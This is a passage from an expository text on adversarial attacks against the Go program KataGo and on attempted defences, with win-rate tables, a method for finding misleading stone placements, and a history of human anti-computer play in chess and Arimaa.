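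The adversary also adapted to deeper search. In 25 games won by a version trained against opponents using at most 256 visits, the last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Training had therefore produced traps that took longer to close, much as a player can exploit the horizon effect by placing a threat just beyond the search depth.

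### Three defences

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

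Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two of their own. They trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | New attack | Target's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
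| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| More positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| More positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

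In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently planning a recapture that is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary then revives one of its dead groups. This attack became much weaker when KataGo searched more, so it looks more like an omission than the ring attack does.

Wu added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the larger-ring adversary. They started from an existing adversary, so the extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1 per cent of what the network under attack had needed.

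The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack. KataGo also lost some of its ordinary strength. With both networks at 4,096 visits, the starting network won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one.

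This defence provided some protection. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The last adversary in the series still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. It used a small diamond-shaped group inside the ring, a variation that makes no difference to a human defender. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the shapes in its training games without learning the general rule that an opponent can capture a ring.

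For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the fault came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might judge a group's safety locally and fail on a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the program needed about 32,768 visits per move to reach the level of top human players. An adversary still beat it with rings. The attack's 467 per cent figure includes training the original adversary, and the additional training took 409 GPU-days.

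Tseng and colleagues suspect that the blind spot comes from how these programs learn, since a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds rings on purpose. They think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually fix it, but producing the attacks took by far the most computation.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a program does badly. It doesn't require training an opponent, so it uses fewer resources, and it isn't limited to one type of program. But a tester who finds a bad situation this way may still not know whether an opponent could bring it about in a game.

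The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack those, so their win rates may not apply to later versions.

### Searching for a misleading stone

Lan and colleagues also used an optimiser to choose where to add the meaningless stones in the test described earlier. They counted a stone as meaningless if adding it changed a stronger search's estimate of the win rate by at most 10 percentage points.

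A typical game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many to give each one the 800 rounds of search that the judge needed. For mistakes in the estimated win rate, Lan and colleagues found a shortcut. Let v be the program's estimate and V the judge's, both from 0 to 1, for a position P and its altered version P′. They were looking for cases that meet two conditions:

|v(P′) − V(P′)| ≥ 0.5 and |V(P) − V(P′)| ≤ 0.1

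Together these imply

|v(P′) − V(P)| ≥ 0.4

The judge has already computed V(P), and v(P′) takes only one quick evaluation when the program plays without search. Checking the last condition first eliminated more than 99 per cent of the altered positions. In most tests of networks without search, the full method was around a hundred times faster than checking every possibility.

They also measured how often an alteration could make KataGo play a losing move, in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, had played against itself:

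| KataGo's rounds of search | Success with one added stone | Success with up to two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The 58 per cent given earlier for losing moves comes from the paper's summary, but the detailed results give that figure for wrong win estimates. Either way, 50 rounds is a very small search, and the sharp drop between 25 and 50 rounds suggests that many of these errors are omissions.

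Three amateur players checked 100 examples drawn from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They could confirm every bad move the program made without search, but only 70 per cent of those it made with search, because those mistakes were subtler.

Lan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's reliance on the most recent moves, which it receives along with the position. The added stones replaced those moves. When KataGo didn't search, averaging the network's priors over two orders of the same moves lowered the attack's success rate from 100 to 89 per cent with up to two added stones, and from 84 to 58 per cent with one.

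Wang and colleagues objected that such positions are unrealistic, since the move history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't steer a real game into the positions they found. But their method checks the program's choice in each position, which measuring a win rate can't do.

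### What an attack can and can't prove

An adversary's win rate against KataGo measures how reliably an opponent can exploit the blind spot. A 97 per cent win rate does not imply a 97 per cent miss rate, because KataGo may play well for most of the game and lose through one mistake that the adversary has learned to set up. The win rate also does not measure how often the same kind of position arises when nobody is trying to create it.

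KataGo's weakness probably came up very rarely in ordinary games. Go players, including professionals, had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. But rarity offers little protection once the method is public, as the human wins showed. The risk is much lower for a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games than for someone who enters it in a tournament.

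A failed attack is even harder to interpret, because an optimiser can get stuck for reasons that have more to do with its starting point or budget than with the planner. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that those versions were safe, but the ninth adversary later beat all of them. The original ring adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

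The adversary's reward also limits which blind spots it can find. It is rewarded for winning, so it learns to create threats that KataGo overlooks. If a planner misses a quick win but still wins slowly, the adversary still loses, so training doesn't teach it to reproduce the mistake. Finding such mistakes requires a different reward, such as the value that the planner's move gives away, V(a\*) − V(a). Lan and colleagues' test for losing moves comes close to this, but it needs a judge to estimate both values.

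### Anti-computer play

Human players looked for weaknesses in programs long before anyone trained an adversary to do it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, strong chess players tried to beat alpha-beta programs with slow plans whose benefits lay beyond the search depth. They avoided exchanges because a program has fewer moves to consider when there are fewer pieces, and so can search deeper. Short tactical traps almost never worked against these programs, but Ramanujan and colleagues showed in experiments that Monte Carlo programs are more vulnerable to them.

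These tactics had mixed results even then. In his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov chose unusual openings so that the machine couldn't rely on its opening book, its stored opening moves. The plan backfired and he lost the match. The inventor of the board game Arimaa responded by designing the game to be hard for alpha-beta programs. A player can take up to four actions in a turn, so the number of possible turns is enormous. In 2015, programs overtook the best human players at Arimaa too.

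The human players started from a known limit of the search and worked out how to exploit it. They knew in advance what kind of plan a program would miss, but this method couldn't uncover a weakness that nobody had thought of. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary without giving it any theory of KataGo's weaknesses, and people identified the ring only by studying the adversary's games. The old tactics became steadily less effective as faster computers searched deeper, but the ring attack still won most of its games against KataGo at 10 million visits per move.
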